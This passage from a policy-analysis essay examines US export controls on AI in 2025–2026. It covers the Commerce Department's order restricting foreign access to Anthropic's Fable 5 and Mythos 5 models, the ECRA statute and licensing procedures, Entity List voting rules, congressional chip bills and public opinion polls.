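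The structural explanation for these events is that the capabilities of the new models left officials little choice. Axios argued in spring 2026 that AI had crossed a threshold that no administration could ignore, even one committed to leaving the industry alone. The timing supports this explanation, because Trump had been in office for more than a year, with most of his AI policies in place, when Anthropic announced Mythos. Within two months of the announcement, he had signed an order to review such models before their release, although his views on regulation would have led most observers to expect the opposite.

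The Center for American Progress, which strongly opposes Trump, conceded that another administration might have acted similarly against Mythos. This is stronger evidence coming from a critic than from an official defending the policy. The restrictions also spread to OpenAI, with which the administration had no comparable quarrel.

But the government treated similar models differently. Axios described GPT-5.5 as matching Mythos, and the government left GPT-5.5 on sale while it restricted Fable. Recalling GPT-5.5 would have been more disruptive, because many businesses already depended on it, whereas Fable was three days old. That might justify the difference, but Lutnick did not give this reason in his letter to Anthropic.

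The framework's exclusion of open models, whose weights anyone can download, is also hard to interpret. On 17 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which CNBC said had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. The US government could not stop Moonshot from releasing it, so a government weighing advantages against drawbacks had less reason to restrict American models of similar ability. Sacks drew that conclusion, warning that the United States would lose the AI race if it "bogged" itself down in rules that others ignored.

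Officials could still have asked American developers to submit open models for review before release, when a review would do the most good, but they excluded these models. Nvidia's staff took part in the meetings on the framework, and Jensen Huang, an advocate of open models, had met Trump and Lutnick the week before. Foreign competition and lobbying would both have pushed officials towards this exclusion, and the published accounts do not show which mattered more.

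### The quarrel with Anthropic

A dispute over the use of Anthropic's models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons led the Pentagon to label the company a supply chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. Rozenshtein cited reports that the government had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities.

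The rest of the government was less hostile to Anthropic than the Pentagon was. The Commerce Department, which issued the order, had an agreement with the company to test its models before release, as the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* noted. The White House had been preparing guidance that would let other agencies use Anthropic's new models despite the Pentagon's label. This looks more like the bargaining among agencies that Allison described than a grudge shared across the government. The Pentagon seems to have wanted to punish the company, while other departments wanted its technology.

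The companies' different responses may also explain why Anthropic received an order and OpenAI only a request. According to Sacks, Anthropic refused to withdraw Fable when officials asked, whereas OpenAI agreed to delay GPT-5.6. Officials may have issued the order because the request had failed, rather than because of a grudge. The best test would be a case in which a company on good terms with the administration refused a similar request, but no such case is publicly known. OpenAI's cooperation is weak evidence of how the government would have treated a refusal, because it came two weeks after the order had shown every developer what could happen if they refused.

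Personal relations probably affected the settlement. According to RUSI, Trump met several AI executives, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, around the G7 summit in mid-June and afterwards said that the company was no longer a national security threat. The first relaxation followed within about ten days. In his letters, Lutnick instead cited progress in the negotiations and Anthropic's new commitments as the reasons. Both explanations could be true, and Trump's statement would have made it easier for officials to accept those commitments.

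### Export law as the nearest tool

The administration may have intended the order to shut down access for everyone, not mainly for foreigners. Grimm shared Shamir's suspicion of this in *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe*, written with a co-author. The two argued that export controls were the easiest way to shut down access, and expected narrower restrictions as American rules for models became more sophisticated.

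The partial release of 26 June suggests that officials cared more about whether they trusted an organisation than about whether its users were foreign. They let foreign employees of approved American organisations use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, while Fable stayed off the market. If foreign nationals had been their main concern, they would have let Americans use Mythos first and kept foreigners out. The distinction made little practical difference to a company in Munich, because none of the reported recipients was foreign.

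Semafor reported that officials also worried about access by a foreign Mythos partner with close links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick's letter of 26 June referred to "diversion risks". Fear of diversion to China, familiar from the chip controls, can explain scrutiny of the Korean company, but not a ban on Anthropic's own engineers.

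If Grimm and his co-author are right, the order is weaker evidence about American policy towards foreigners than it first appeared. A government with the domestic power to suspend a model might have used that power instead, and foreigners would have lost access along with everyone else. But the tool the government chose still disadvantaged allies, because it made nationality the legal basis of the restriction.

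### Eighteen days

So quick a reversal fits the structural account only if equivalents, costs or officials' knowledge of the models had changed.

The availability of equivalent models does not explain why the order ended when it did. Anthropic argued from the first day that GPT-5.5 could do the same things, and Kimi K3 came out more than two weeks after the order ended. The ban did cause growing problems, but officials could have foreseen most of them when they ordered a company to cut off all its foreign customers. More than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected that the ban was hampering defensive work, allies complained, and a long ban could have damaged confidence in American AI companies.

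New information is a better but incomplete explanation. Baran reported that BIS had updated its evaluation of the diversion risk from both models before it withdrew the controls. Officials presumably learned more about the safeguards during two weeks of daily talks. But they had worked with Anthropic to test those safeguards before the launch, so they could have learned much of this earlier. The three published commitments mostly gave the government earlier warning of problems and a say in later releases, and none required Anthropic to make the model less capable.

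The reversal counts against the idea that national security required this ban. It counts much less against Leicht's broader argument that restrictions shrink without disappearing. By August the administration had withdrawn the export order, but it had obtained Anthropic's commitments, OpenAI's cooperation and a review process for the most capable closed models. Leicht wrote *Locked Down* after the order had ended, so he can't be credited with predicting the June events. They do meet the condition his argument requires, because officials dropped the restriction but kept their influence over releases.

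### Biden's control on weights

Biden's officials had also tried to keep frontier models out of the wrong hands, but in a very different way.

| Matter | Biden's control on weights, January 2025 | Order of June 2026 | Framework of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Unpublished models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks |
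| What it restricted | Export of the weights, but not use of hosted models | Any access by foreign nationals | Access before and during a government review, then early access for chosen partners |
| Allies | 18 partners exempt under security conditions | No exemption | Unclear whether foreign governments can be partners |
| Procedure | Published rule with a general threshold | Private letter to one company | Unpublished and officially voluntary |
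| Outcome | BIS never enforced it and repealed it in November 2026 | Withdrawn after 18 days | Still unpublished in mid-October |

Changes in the technology may explain part of the difference in scope. Biden's officials worried about stolen weights and did not restrict hosted models, at a time when no public model could find software flaws as Mythos later did. By June 2026 a customer could do serious harm without possessing the weights, so any government would have had more reason to restrict use. The Biden rule would not have prevented Fable's release, so a Democratic administration that wanted to stop it would also have needed a new measure.

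The difference in procedure is harder to attribute to the technology. Officials who believed a danger was immediate had reason to act by letter, because a published rule takes months to write. But the administration had two months between Mythos's announcement and Fable's release to set a standard for all developers, and it was still keeping its standard secret in October.

The technology does not explain the treatment of allies either. A British bank that uses Mythos to find flaws in its own systems poses much the same risk as an American bank. Biden's rule exempted Britain on conditions, while Trump's officials refused Britain any exemption in June and then gave access to more than 100 American organisations. Biden's officials had ranked allies too, so a Democratic administration might also have made some of them wait, but it would have been less likely to refuse all of them at once.

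## Evidence from laws and agencies

Officials improvised much of the policy on AI models, but they acted under a permanent statute and worked in departments that had licensed exports for decades. Such institutions could make a policy outlast the people who chose it. A statute might require later presidents to continue it, voting rules might make it hard to reverse, and experienced staff might keep applying it under new leaders.

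### Why Congress passed ECRA

The United States had no export control statute in force for most of the 24 years before 2018. The Export Administration Act of 1979 lapsed in 1994, and Congress revived it for only ten months, from November 2000. Presidents kept the controls in force by declaring a national emergency and using emergency economic powers, according to *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021), a report for Congress. Clinton, George W. Bush, Obama and Trump relied on this method, and Gerald Ford had used an older emergency law in the same way in 1976.

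Presidents of both parties kept the controls when they could have let them end, which suggests that a lasting inclination to restrict explains the policy's survival much better than statutes do. Habit may also have played a part, since a president can renew an emergency with just a signature, while ending the controls would have meant closing a whole licensing system.

By 2018 members of both parties wanted a permanent law, mostly because of China. Ed Royce, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced ECRA with the committee's senior Democrat, Eliot Engel. According to the National Law Review, his main reason was that Chinese policies increasingly forced American companies to hand over sensitive technology as a condition of doing business in China. In a speech published in the committee's *House Protects U.S. National Security, Economic Prosperity* (2018), Royce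 added that the emergency powers had not kept pace with technology, and he named AI among the technologies that officials should identify and control. Royce was promoting his own bill, but he spoke more than four years before the chip controls of October 2022, so the speech is good evidence that Congress was already worried about AI exports.

The committee agreed by unanimous consent to seek a quick vote on the bill, according to LegiScan's *Export Control Reform Act of 2018* (2018). The House then passed a version of it, as part of a bill on foreign investment, by 400 votes to 2 (Congressional Record, *Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018*, 2018). Congress finally enacted it in the annual defence act, which passed the House by 359 votes to 54 and the Senate by 87 to 10, according to Senator Jack Reed's *Reed Floor Speech on FY2019 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA)*.

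These votes overstate the support for ECRA itself, because members were voting on much larger bills. But some opponents wanted stricter controls. Senator Marco Rubio voted against the defence act because Congress had removed penalties on ZTE from it, according to Defense One's *Senate passes 2019 NDAA* (2018).

### What the act requires

The part of ECRA most relevant to AI covers "emerging and foundational technologies". *Title 50* of the U.S. Code (2021) requires the president to run a regular process, with the main departments, to identify technologies that are essential to national security and not already covered by certain existing controls. The Commerce Department must then control each one and, at a minimum, require a licence for exports to countries under a US arms embargo, including China. *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls*, a summary by Akin Gump, a law firm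 that advises exporters, pointed out that BIS already had a procedure for controlling new technologies. ECRA therefore mainly required the government to use a power it already had.

BIS carried out this duty slowly. In November 2018 it asked for advice on 14 broad categories of technology, including AI and microprocessors. By June 2021 it had controlled about a dozen narrow items, most of which international export control groups had already agreed on. These included software for making the masks used in extreme ultraviolet chipmaking, but BIS had imposed no general control on AI models. Fergusson and colleagues recorded that industry groups had urged BIS to keep controls narrow, while some members of Congress complained about the pace. The act sets no deadline for identifying any particular technology, and officials have no duty to control a technology until they identify it.

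The act leaves similar discretion elsewhere.

| Matter | What ECRA requires | What it leaves to the executive |
|---|---|---|
| Items | The president must control exports for stated purposes | Which items to control, and how strictly |
| Emerging technologies | A process to identify them; licences for countries under an arms embargo | Which technologies qualify; whether to grant the licences |
| Licence applications | Appropriate agencies take part; officials refuse exports that would significantly harm the defence industry | How the agencies vote |
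| New controls | Advance notice to two congressional committees of changes to the regulations | Whether to change the regulations or write to one company instead |

Congress wrote stricter terms for countries that support terrorism. Exports that could add significantly to their military strength need a licence, and officials must notify Congress 30 days before issuing one. The president can take a country off the terrorism list only after certifying to Congress that its conduct has changed. ECRA has no comparable provision for selling AI chips to China.

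An agency can stop carrying out even a specific legal duty if it loses interest in it. The 1979 act required the Defense Department to keep a list of militarily critical technologies. In 2013 GAO, which had no stake in the list, reported that the department no longer updated it and that officials did not use it to decide licences. The act had lapsed by then, which weakens the example, but officials still ran the rest of the control system under emergency powers.

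### How four departments decide a licence

The licensing procedure is older than ECRA. Clinton created it by executive order in December 1995, and it has remained in place through five changes of party in the White House. Commerce receives each application, and Defense, State and Energy can review any of them. If they disagree, the dispute can go through three committees and then to the president.

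| Stage | Who decides | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Referral | Commerce sends the application to the other departments | 9 days |
| Review | Each department makes a recommendation; silence counts as no objection | 30 days |
| Operating Committee | The chair, whom the commerce secretary selects | 14 days |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries, by majority vote | 5 days to appeal, 11 to decide |
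| Export Administration Review Board | The four department heads, by majority vote | 5 days to appeal, 11 to decide |
| President | The president alone | 5 days to appeal, no limit to decide |

The periods before the president's decision add up to 90 days, although officials can stop the clock while they wait for information.

This procedure favors Commerce in the first dispute, because the Operating Committee's chair can approve a sale even if Defense, State and Energy all oppose it. Those three departments have the advantage on appeal, but a presidential appointee from one of them has to file it. Defense may save such appeals for the cases it cares about most.

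Some observers thought Commerce was giving too little weight to the Defense Department's objections. Congress responded in ECRA by providing that the Operating Committee "may" decide certain cases by majority vote, including those on emerging technology. Fergusson and colleagues described this as a requirement, but the wording allows the chair to keep deciding alone. A House bill printed in the Congressional Record (2024) would have changed "may" to "shall" and extended the rule to all countries under a comprehensive arms embargo. Its sponsors evidently doubted that the existing text bound Commerce.

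### Why names stay on the Entity List

The rules for the Entity List favour restriction more explicitly. BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* lets the committee of departments add a company by majority vote but requires a unanimous vote to remove one. CustomsMobile's copy of the federal regulations had the same rule in August 2026.

This rule makes the list grow even if the departments have no bias towards restriction. Suppose that four departments vote independently and that each is as likely to vote yes as no. Their votes can fall in 16 equally likely ways. Five of these contain at least three yes votes, which is enough to add a company, but only one contains the four needed to remove it. Then:

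- 160 proposals to add a company × 5/16 = 50 companies added
- 50 requests for removal × 1/16 ≈ 3 companies removed

The list gains about 47 names. If a majority could also remove companies, about 16 of the 50 would come off. Real departments do not vote at random, and their views tend to persist, so removals may be even rarer than random voting would suggest. A company that at least three departments wanted to list will seldom persuade all four to remove it.

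The voting rule is only one reason for the list's growth. BIS first published the list in 1997 to warn exporters about buyers linked to weapons of mass destruction. In August 2008, under George W. Bush, it widened the grounds for listing and set procedures for companies to request removal (Federal Register, 2008). The list had 1,644 entries by fiscal 2020. BIS added many of the later entries for reasons the original list did not cover, such as involvement in repression in Xinjiang.

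BIS reverses the rule for its list of trusted foreign buyers, who can receive certain goods without individual licences. According to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, the departments must be unanimous to admit a buyer, but a majority can remove one. Yet AMEC, the Chinese toolmaker, stayed on this list until December 2024, so a rule that makes restriction easy does not ensure that officials will use it.

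The unanimity requirement also protects a listing less than it seems. A department that loses a vote can appeal to the same higher committees that settle licence disputes, where a majority is enough, and finally to the president. One department can therefore block a removal that no senior official cares about, but not one that the president wants. BIS can also amend the requirement without a new law, because it is only a regulation.

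Presidents can weaken a listing without removing the company. Huawei has stayed on the Entity List since 2019, through two changes of party. In that time, BIS licensed large sales to it, and the Trump administration suspended the affiliates rule. Listings have lasted better than the strictness of the restrictions, as the voting rule would lead us to expect. But Huawei is an unusually prominent target, and many presidents might have kept it on the list under any voting rule.

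### Who takes the blame

Officials have a personal reason to refuse export licences, whoever is president. If they approve an export that later helps the Chinese military, they may have to explain it to Congress, whereas refusing a harmless sale mainly hurts the exporter, which may be unable to prove that the sale was harmless. ECRA adds to this imbalance by keeping licence files confidential, so the public is most likely to hear about an approval when it goes wrong. The scandal that led to the satellite law for fiscal 1999 began this way.

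Commerce faced similar criticism in November 2026. *Commerce Department under pressure for delaying export controls on Nvidia chips* (Robbins, Schmitz and Larson, 2026) reported that the department was under scrutiny for clearing Chinese companies to handle Nvidia chips.

Exporters point to the opposite mistake. In August 2026 the US-China Business Council published a survey of its members, many of whom had long delays getting licences for China. *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026) reports that 82 percent of the affected companies said a Chinese or other foreign supplier was ready to take the order. The council represents companies that want to sell to China, so it has an interest in presenting the delays as pointless. But if its members are right, the delays cost them sales and denied China very little.

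The low refusal rate at BIS is evidence against the idea that fear of blame controls licensing. In 2019 BIS reviewed nearly 33,000 applications to export physical goods to all destinations. It approved about 85 percent, denied just over 1 percent and returned the rest, usually because they were incomplete or needed no licence. The refusal rate is low partly because some exporters expected a refusal and did not apply, and many approvals came with conditions. Even so, it suggests that officials were willing to take responsibility for many sales. Officials who fear blame may also find it safer to delay a decision than to refuse, because they do not have to defend a decision they have not made.

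The president can remove much of this pressure by making the decision himself. After Trump announced the H200 sales, officials who approved a sale were carrying out his policy, and those who obstructed it risked his displeasure. So the asymmetry of blame is likely to matter most in routine cases that never reach the White House.

### People and capacity

Experienced officials can make a policy last by teaching new appointees how it works and warning them about its risks. They can also keep some influence after leaving. Kevin Wolf, a former assistant secretary of commerce for export administration, told a congressional commission in 2019 that officials would have to define "foreign military intelligence services" carefully in carrying out ECRA, or the new controls could have "unnecessary collateral consequences". Wolf's public warning did not stop later officials from using the department's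 rule on military-intelligence uses broadly. Seven years later, the Commerce Department cited that rule in its order to Anthropic, which cut off ordinary customers in allied countries.

Some people with this experience move to companies that deal with the government. In October 2026, two former prosecutors who had spent years on export controls and related work at the Justice and Commerce departments announced a new law firm, according to Law360's *Ex-DOJ, Commerce Dept. Leaders Open Export Controls Shop*.

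Former officials have also criticised the department since Trump's return. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, some described Howard Lutnick's leadership as marked by "chaos" and "micromanaging", and alleged that the department had failed to act on evidence of chip smuggling. They knew the department from the inside, but some may have wanted to distance themselves from its failures, and people who leave an agency are often less satisfied than those who stay. Their complaints are therefore useful evidence about particular decisions but weaker evidence about how well the remaining staff could work.

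BIS had a heavy workload well before these departures. In 2018 it processed about 55 percent more applications than in 2010, largely because the Obama reforms had moved many items from the State Department's control to its own. In 2019 it reviewed about 130 applications per working day. Members of both parties have objected to proposed cuts in its budget, as Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* reported. Industry was also becoming alarmed, since even companies that dislike a licence requirement need somebody to process their applications.

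A smaller BIS could become stricter towards honest exporters and more lenient towards dishonest ones without anyone intending either change. Companies that obey the law cannot ship until officials decide on their applications, so losing licensing staff reduces legal sales, while losing investigators makes smuggling easier. The 2026 complaints about slow licences and ignored smuggling are consistent with this.

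They are also consistent with deliberate choices by the department's leaders. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) observed in November that Commerce was emphasising enforcement and engaging less with industry, which would make it harder for companies to understand the rules. This observation and the former officials' allegations could both be true, because a department can put more effort into enforcement overall while avoiding a few politically difficult cases.

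### When the checks give way

Objections within the government also failed to stop Commerce from clearing Chinese companies to handle Nvidia chips. Robbins and colleagues reported that Commerce gave the clearances despite national security concerns from cabinet officials and US intelligence agencies. In a licence dispute, cabinet members on the Review Board could have outvoted the commerce secretary. The CIA director attends that board but has no vote. The cabinet officials may not have pressed their objections that far, or the clearances may not have required a licence.

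In other cases the White House took over the decision. Trump reopened sales of the H20 after hearing from Nvidia's chief executive, and the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the remote-access rule of November 2026. The same weakness in the procedure allowed looser controls in the first case and tighter ones in the second, so it does not consistently favour restriction.

Payments from chip sales have tested the law more directly. ECRA forbids any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application, and the Constitution forbids Congress to tax exports. Yet Nvidia and AMD agreed in 2025 to give the government a share of their revenue from some chip sales to China. For the H200, the administration instead imposed a tariff on chips passing through the United States. An import tariff is easier to distinguish from a licence fee or an export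 tax. This suggests that the legal limits influenced the form of the payment, though they did not stop the government from making money from sales it could have refused.

The companies had little reason to challenge these arrangements in court, because they wanted to make the sales. A challenge would also have been difficult, because ECRA exempts most export control decisions from the statute that normally requires agencies to take public comment and lets courts review their actions. Plaintiffs can still look for other grounds, as the company that sued over the Anthropic order did.

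Private letters avoid another check. The act requires the president to notify two congressional committees before amending the export regulations and to explain the reasons. On its face, this requirement does not apply to a letter to one company, because the letter does not amend the regulations. The Entity List committee can also choose to send a letter instead of publishing a change, and under its procedure a deputy assistant secretary signs the letter. The order to Anthropic came from Lutnick himself, and Just Security called its breadth unprecedented.

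Congress can obtain some of the information withheld from the public. The department must provide licence applications and related records if the chairman or senior minority member of a relevant committee requests them. The committee generally cannot publish confidential material unless the full committee votes to do so. Lawmakers can therefore use this power to learn about a decision and question officials privately, but not to reverse it.

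### A limit on presidents or a tool for them

ECRA was meant partly to bring order to controls that had depended on emergency powers. Its statement of policy calls for a "transparent, predictable, and timely" system and allows officials to use their authority only to further all of the act's objectives. But the act also made that authority permanent, so a president no longer needs to declare an emergency or ask Congress for a renewal. Because courts have only a limited role, it has proved easier for officials to use these powers than for anyone to hold them to the act's objectives.

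The section on emerging technologies is the clearest example. Congress wrote it to make officials identify dangerous technologies through a regular process with public comment, but they had identified few by 2021. Yet the June 2026 order to Anthropic, which restricted two models overnight, relied partly on the section's provision for interim controls, though that basis is disputed.

Leicht suggested in *Locked Down* that anyone who read the export regulations and the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial production for national defence, would see how quickly a president could turn an AI company into a "locked-down quasi-governmental body". He suspected that someone on Biden's staff had read them with this in mind, and he thought Trump's officials could do the same. He had no direct evidence, but the laws were available to both administrations. Leicht wanted Congress to legislate soon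 because he thought laws passed late or in reaction to a crisis often gave presidents more power.

Congress has continued to look for procedural remedies. Ten days after the Anthropic order, *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security* (Bennet, 2026) described a proposal to reform licensing that included new technical advisory committees. ECRA already directs the commerce secretary to appoint such committees. Better advice might improve decisions, but a president would not have to follow it.

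The satellite law bound presidents because it named the items and removed the power to move them to a more lenient system. ECRA doesn't name any AI chips or models. It gives presidents permanent authority to keep restricting them, but also lets presidents allow sales by approving licences.

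## Evidence from votes, licensing records and opinion polls

ECRA lets the president approve chip sales to China, and since 2025 members of both parties in Congress have tried to limit that power. There are figures for their votes, the companies BIS lists, the licences it grants and public opinion. These figures are hard to interpret because a bill can win a large majority without changing much, and BIS can list many companies while licensing large sales to them.

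### Five bills on chips

On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill. It contains measures on chip exports, chip tracking and chipmaking equipment, as Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*. Three of the five main chip bills had covered the same subjects.

| Bill | What it would do | Recorded vote | Latest known status |
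|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act | Extend export law to foreigners who use controlled items over a network | House, 369–22 | In a Senate committee since January 2026; the defence bill has its own provision on remote access |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Let Congress block exports of advanced AI chips to adversaries | House committee, 42–2 | Defence bill would give Congress power over such exports |
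| Chip Security Act | Make chip companies add security measures to detect smuggling | House committee, 42–0 | Defence bill has new tracking requirements |
| MATCH Act | Push allies to match US limits on chipmaking equipment | House committee, with support from both parties | Softened version in the defence bill |
| GAIN AI Act | Put American customers ahead of buyers in countries under a US arms embargo | None of its own; part of a Senate defence bill that passed 77–20 | Left out of the final defence bill in December 2025 |

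The clearest party tally is for the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed on 12 January 2026. Republicans voted 167 to 22 for the bill and Democrats 202 to 0, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of January 12, 2026* (2026). The Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it 51–0 in April 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *Remote Access Security Act*.

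The chip bill's 94 percent support was only somewhat higher than uncontroversial bills ordinarily get. House leaders used a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, which they normally reserve for bills they expect to pass easily. On the same day and by the same procedure, the House passed two bills on trade with Haiti and Africa with 88 and 86 percent support.

The committee vote on the AI OVERWATCH Act is better evidence, because Republicans took a political risk by supporting it. The White House opposed the bill, according to Roll Call (2026), and Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) reported that many of Trump's supporters saw it as undermining his authority. Two Republicans voted against it, a third voted "present", and every other member who voted, from either party, supported it.

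Members agreed even more readily on enforcing existing controls. The Chip Security Act passed the same committee without opposition, according to Representative Bill Huizenga's office in *UNANIMOUS*. In May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report illegal exports, as Senator Mark Warner's office announced in *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). These votes are weak evidence of how strict Congress wants the controls to be, because a member who wants to sell China many more chips can still vote to punish smugglers.

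Committee members had also agreed under a Democratic president. In 2024 the Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill to make it easier for the president to restrict exports of AI models, and Inside U.S. Trade's *House Foreign Affairs Committee advances bill to facilitate export curbs* described the support as overwhelming and bipartisan. That bill would have given Biden more power, while the AI OVERWATCH Act would take some away from Trump, but both would have made it easier to restrict exports.

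### When Congress and the president disagreed

The first serious clash was over the GAIN AI Act. In September 2025 David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, urged Senate Republicans to drop it from their defence bill, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). They kept it, but the House version did not include it. Nextgov's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) listed Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association among the act's opponents and Microsoft among its supporters. Microsoft and Amazon buy large numbers of Nvidia's chips, and the act would have protected their supply.

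Negotiators left the act out of the final text in December. Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* called this a major win for Nvidia, whose chief executive had come to Washington that week. Later that month Trump announced the H200 sales. He had prevailed without a veto, much as he had over ZTE in 2018.

Votes on whole defence bills are almost useless as a measure of support for chip controls. The Senate passed its version, which included the GAIN AI Act, by 77 votes to 20 (Washington Technology, *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*, 2025). Two months later it passed the final version, which left the act out, by the same 77 to 20 (Picon, *NDAA with energy, environment mandates clears Congress*, 2025). The following July the House passed its next defence bill by only 216 to 212, almost on party lines. That dispute was over the war in Iran, according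 to Lee (*House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026).

By that time senators were planning to put the AI OVERWATCH, MATCH and Chip Security Acts into their own defence bill (*Tech*, 2026, a news item on Senator Jim Banks's website). China protested at once (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The scandal over Nvidia and Megaspeed broke about four months later and gave the measures new momentum. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, supported the chip bills for the first time (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). His committee had received the Remote Access Security Act in January and had taken no recorded action on it by June.

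If the defence bill becomes law, it will restrict Trump less than its supporters once hoped. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under Biden, told Shepardson and Freifeld that it would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access. Trump's officials already reviewed Blackwell sales under a presumption of denial, and BIS had issued its own remote-access rule in November, so these two provisions would mostly prevent the president from relaxing existing controls. McGuire did not mention a ban on the H200, although Congress might be able to use its new power over exports to block those sales.

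The committee's version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would have banned Blackwell sales for two years. An 18-month ban starting in December 2026 would end in June 2028, about seven months before the next president takes office. Unless Congress renewed it, it would bind only Trump, whereas the 1998 satellite law bound three presidents.

### What the midterms changed

The November 2026 elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In mid-November, WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) put the results at 256 Democrats to 169 Republicans in the House and 55 to 44 in the Senate, with a few seats unaccounted for. AI was a prominent campaign issue, but the law firm's examples were jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, so the result is poor evidence that voters wanted stricter chip controls.

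Democrats can now hold hearings and issue subpoenas without Republican help, and WilmerHale expected them to ask how the Commerce Department approved chip sales to China. While still in the minority, senior House Democrats had already given Howard Lutnick until 1 December to hand over records on whether officials had halted the Megaspeed investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). An official who expects a subpoena has more reason to refuse a doubtful licence, so the elections could make licensing stricter without any new law.

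Passing a law over Trump's objection would still require Republican votes. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes:

- 290 votes in the House, or 34 more than the 256 Democrats
- 67 votes in the Senate, or 12 more than the 55 Democrats

The House figure looks achievable, since 167 Republicans voted for the Remote Access Security Act. But it is much easier for members to vote for a bill than to override a veto by a president of their own party, and the Senate has not held a comparable vote on chips alone.

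Control of Congress will change in January 2027, while the president will stay the same and China will still be the rival. If licensing becomes stricter during 2027 without a new scandal or a sudden Chinese advance, the change in party control will be a likely cause.

### Counting listings and licences

The number of Chinese names on the Entity List seems a natural way to compare presidents. The supercomputing cases show how easily it misleads. In the three main groups of such listings, BIS added four Chinese bodies under Obama, five in Trump's first term and seven under Biden. Dividing by years in office gives:

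- Obama: 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5 a year
- First Trump term: 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25 a year
- Biden: 7 ÷ 4 = 1.75 a year

Biden was the strictest by this measure, unless aliases count as names. In 2019 Trump's officials also added four aliases for a university that was already on the list. Counting them raises Trump's total to nine, or 2.25 a year, and puts him ahead of Biden. These groups are only a small part of the list, but a count of the whole list would also have to settle whether to include aliases. It would also depend heavily on a few days with many additions, such as the day in December 2024 when BIS added 140 names.

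Even a perfect count of listed names would measure how active officials were, not how much they restricted. The October 2022 rule covered every Chinese buyer of advanced chips without listing anyone, and neither the affiliates rule nor its suspension changed the number of names. Each listed company also counts the same, whether BIS reviews its license applications case by case or is almost certain to refuse them.

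The H200 policy shows how much one rule can matter. According to a report linked by EconoTimes, US records showed approvals for more than 879,000 AI chips for China. To offset those approvals by listing a hundred companies, BIS would have to pick companies that would each otherwise have bought about 8,800 chips, more than four times as many as DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Listing a hundred small traders would add as many names but have almost no effect. Both kinds of decision were in the news in November 2026, when the Commerce Department had restricted seven Asian firms and documents showed that it had approved very large sales to Chinese companies, according to *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026).

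The figure of 879,000 is also close to CNAS's estimate of the January 2026 policy's limit, nearly 900,000. If the approvals all came under that policy, officials had licensed almost everything it was expected to allow. The chips may not have reached China, because the Chinese government had imposed its own restrictions.

Refusal rates are an even worse measure of strictness than listings, because exporters who expect a refusal often do not apply. Suppose exporters plan 1,000 sales and officials would refuse 100 of them. If exporters apply for all 1,000, the refusal rate is 10 percent. If they do not apply for 90 of the 100 that would be refused, officials refuse 10 of 910 applications, and the rate falls to 1.1 percent under the same policy.

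The number of applications can mislead too. It fell when Clinton loosened the computer controls, because fewer sales needed a licence, and rose after the Obama reforms gave BIS more items to handle. Processing times are somewhat more informative, since a long delay can make an exporter lose the sale, but staff shortages lengthen them just as stricter policy does. A fair comparison of presidents would look at how each handled applications to sell the same product to the same kind of buyer, but the licence files needed for this are confidential under ECRA.

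### What the public thinks

In a 2026 survey, 69 percent of Americans supported prohibiting US companies from selling China "sensitive high-tech products", according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations*. The figure was similar in 2025. OPB's *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs* (2026) reported almost the same result in May, perhaps from the same survey.

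Support for the chip bills was nearly as high among likely voters in *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (AI Policy Institute, 2026). The institute, which favours such controls, described each bill to respondents by its purpose. For instance, it said the MATCH Act would make companies in allied countries follow the same rules as American ones, which sounds fair, but did not mention that allies might object.

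| Question | All | Republicans | Independents | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibit sales of sensitive high-tech products to China | 69% | 87% | 65% | 61% |
| Support the AI OVERWATCH Act | 66% | 72% | 61% | 63% |
| Support the MATCH Act | 63% | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Support the Chip Security Act | 60% | 68% | 54% | 57% |

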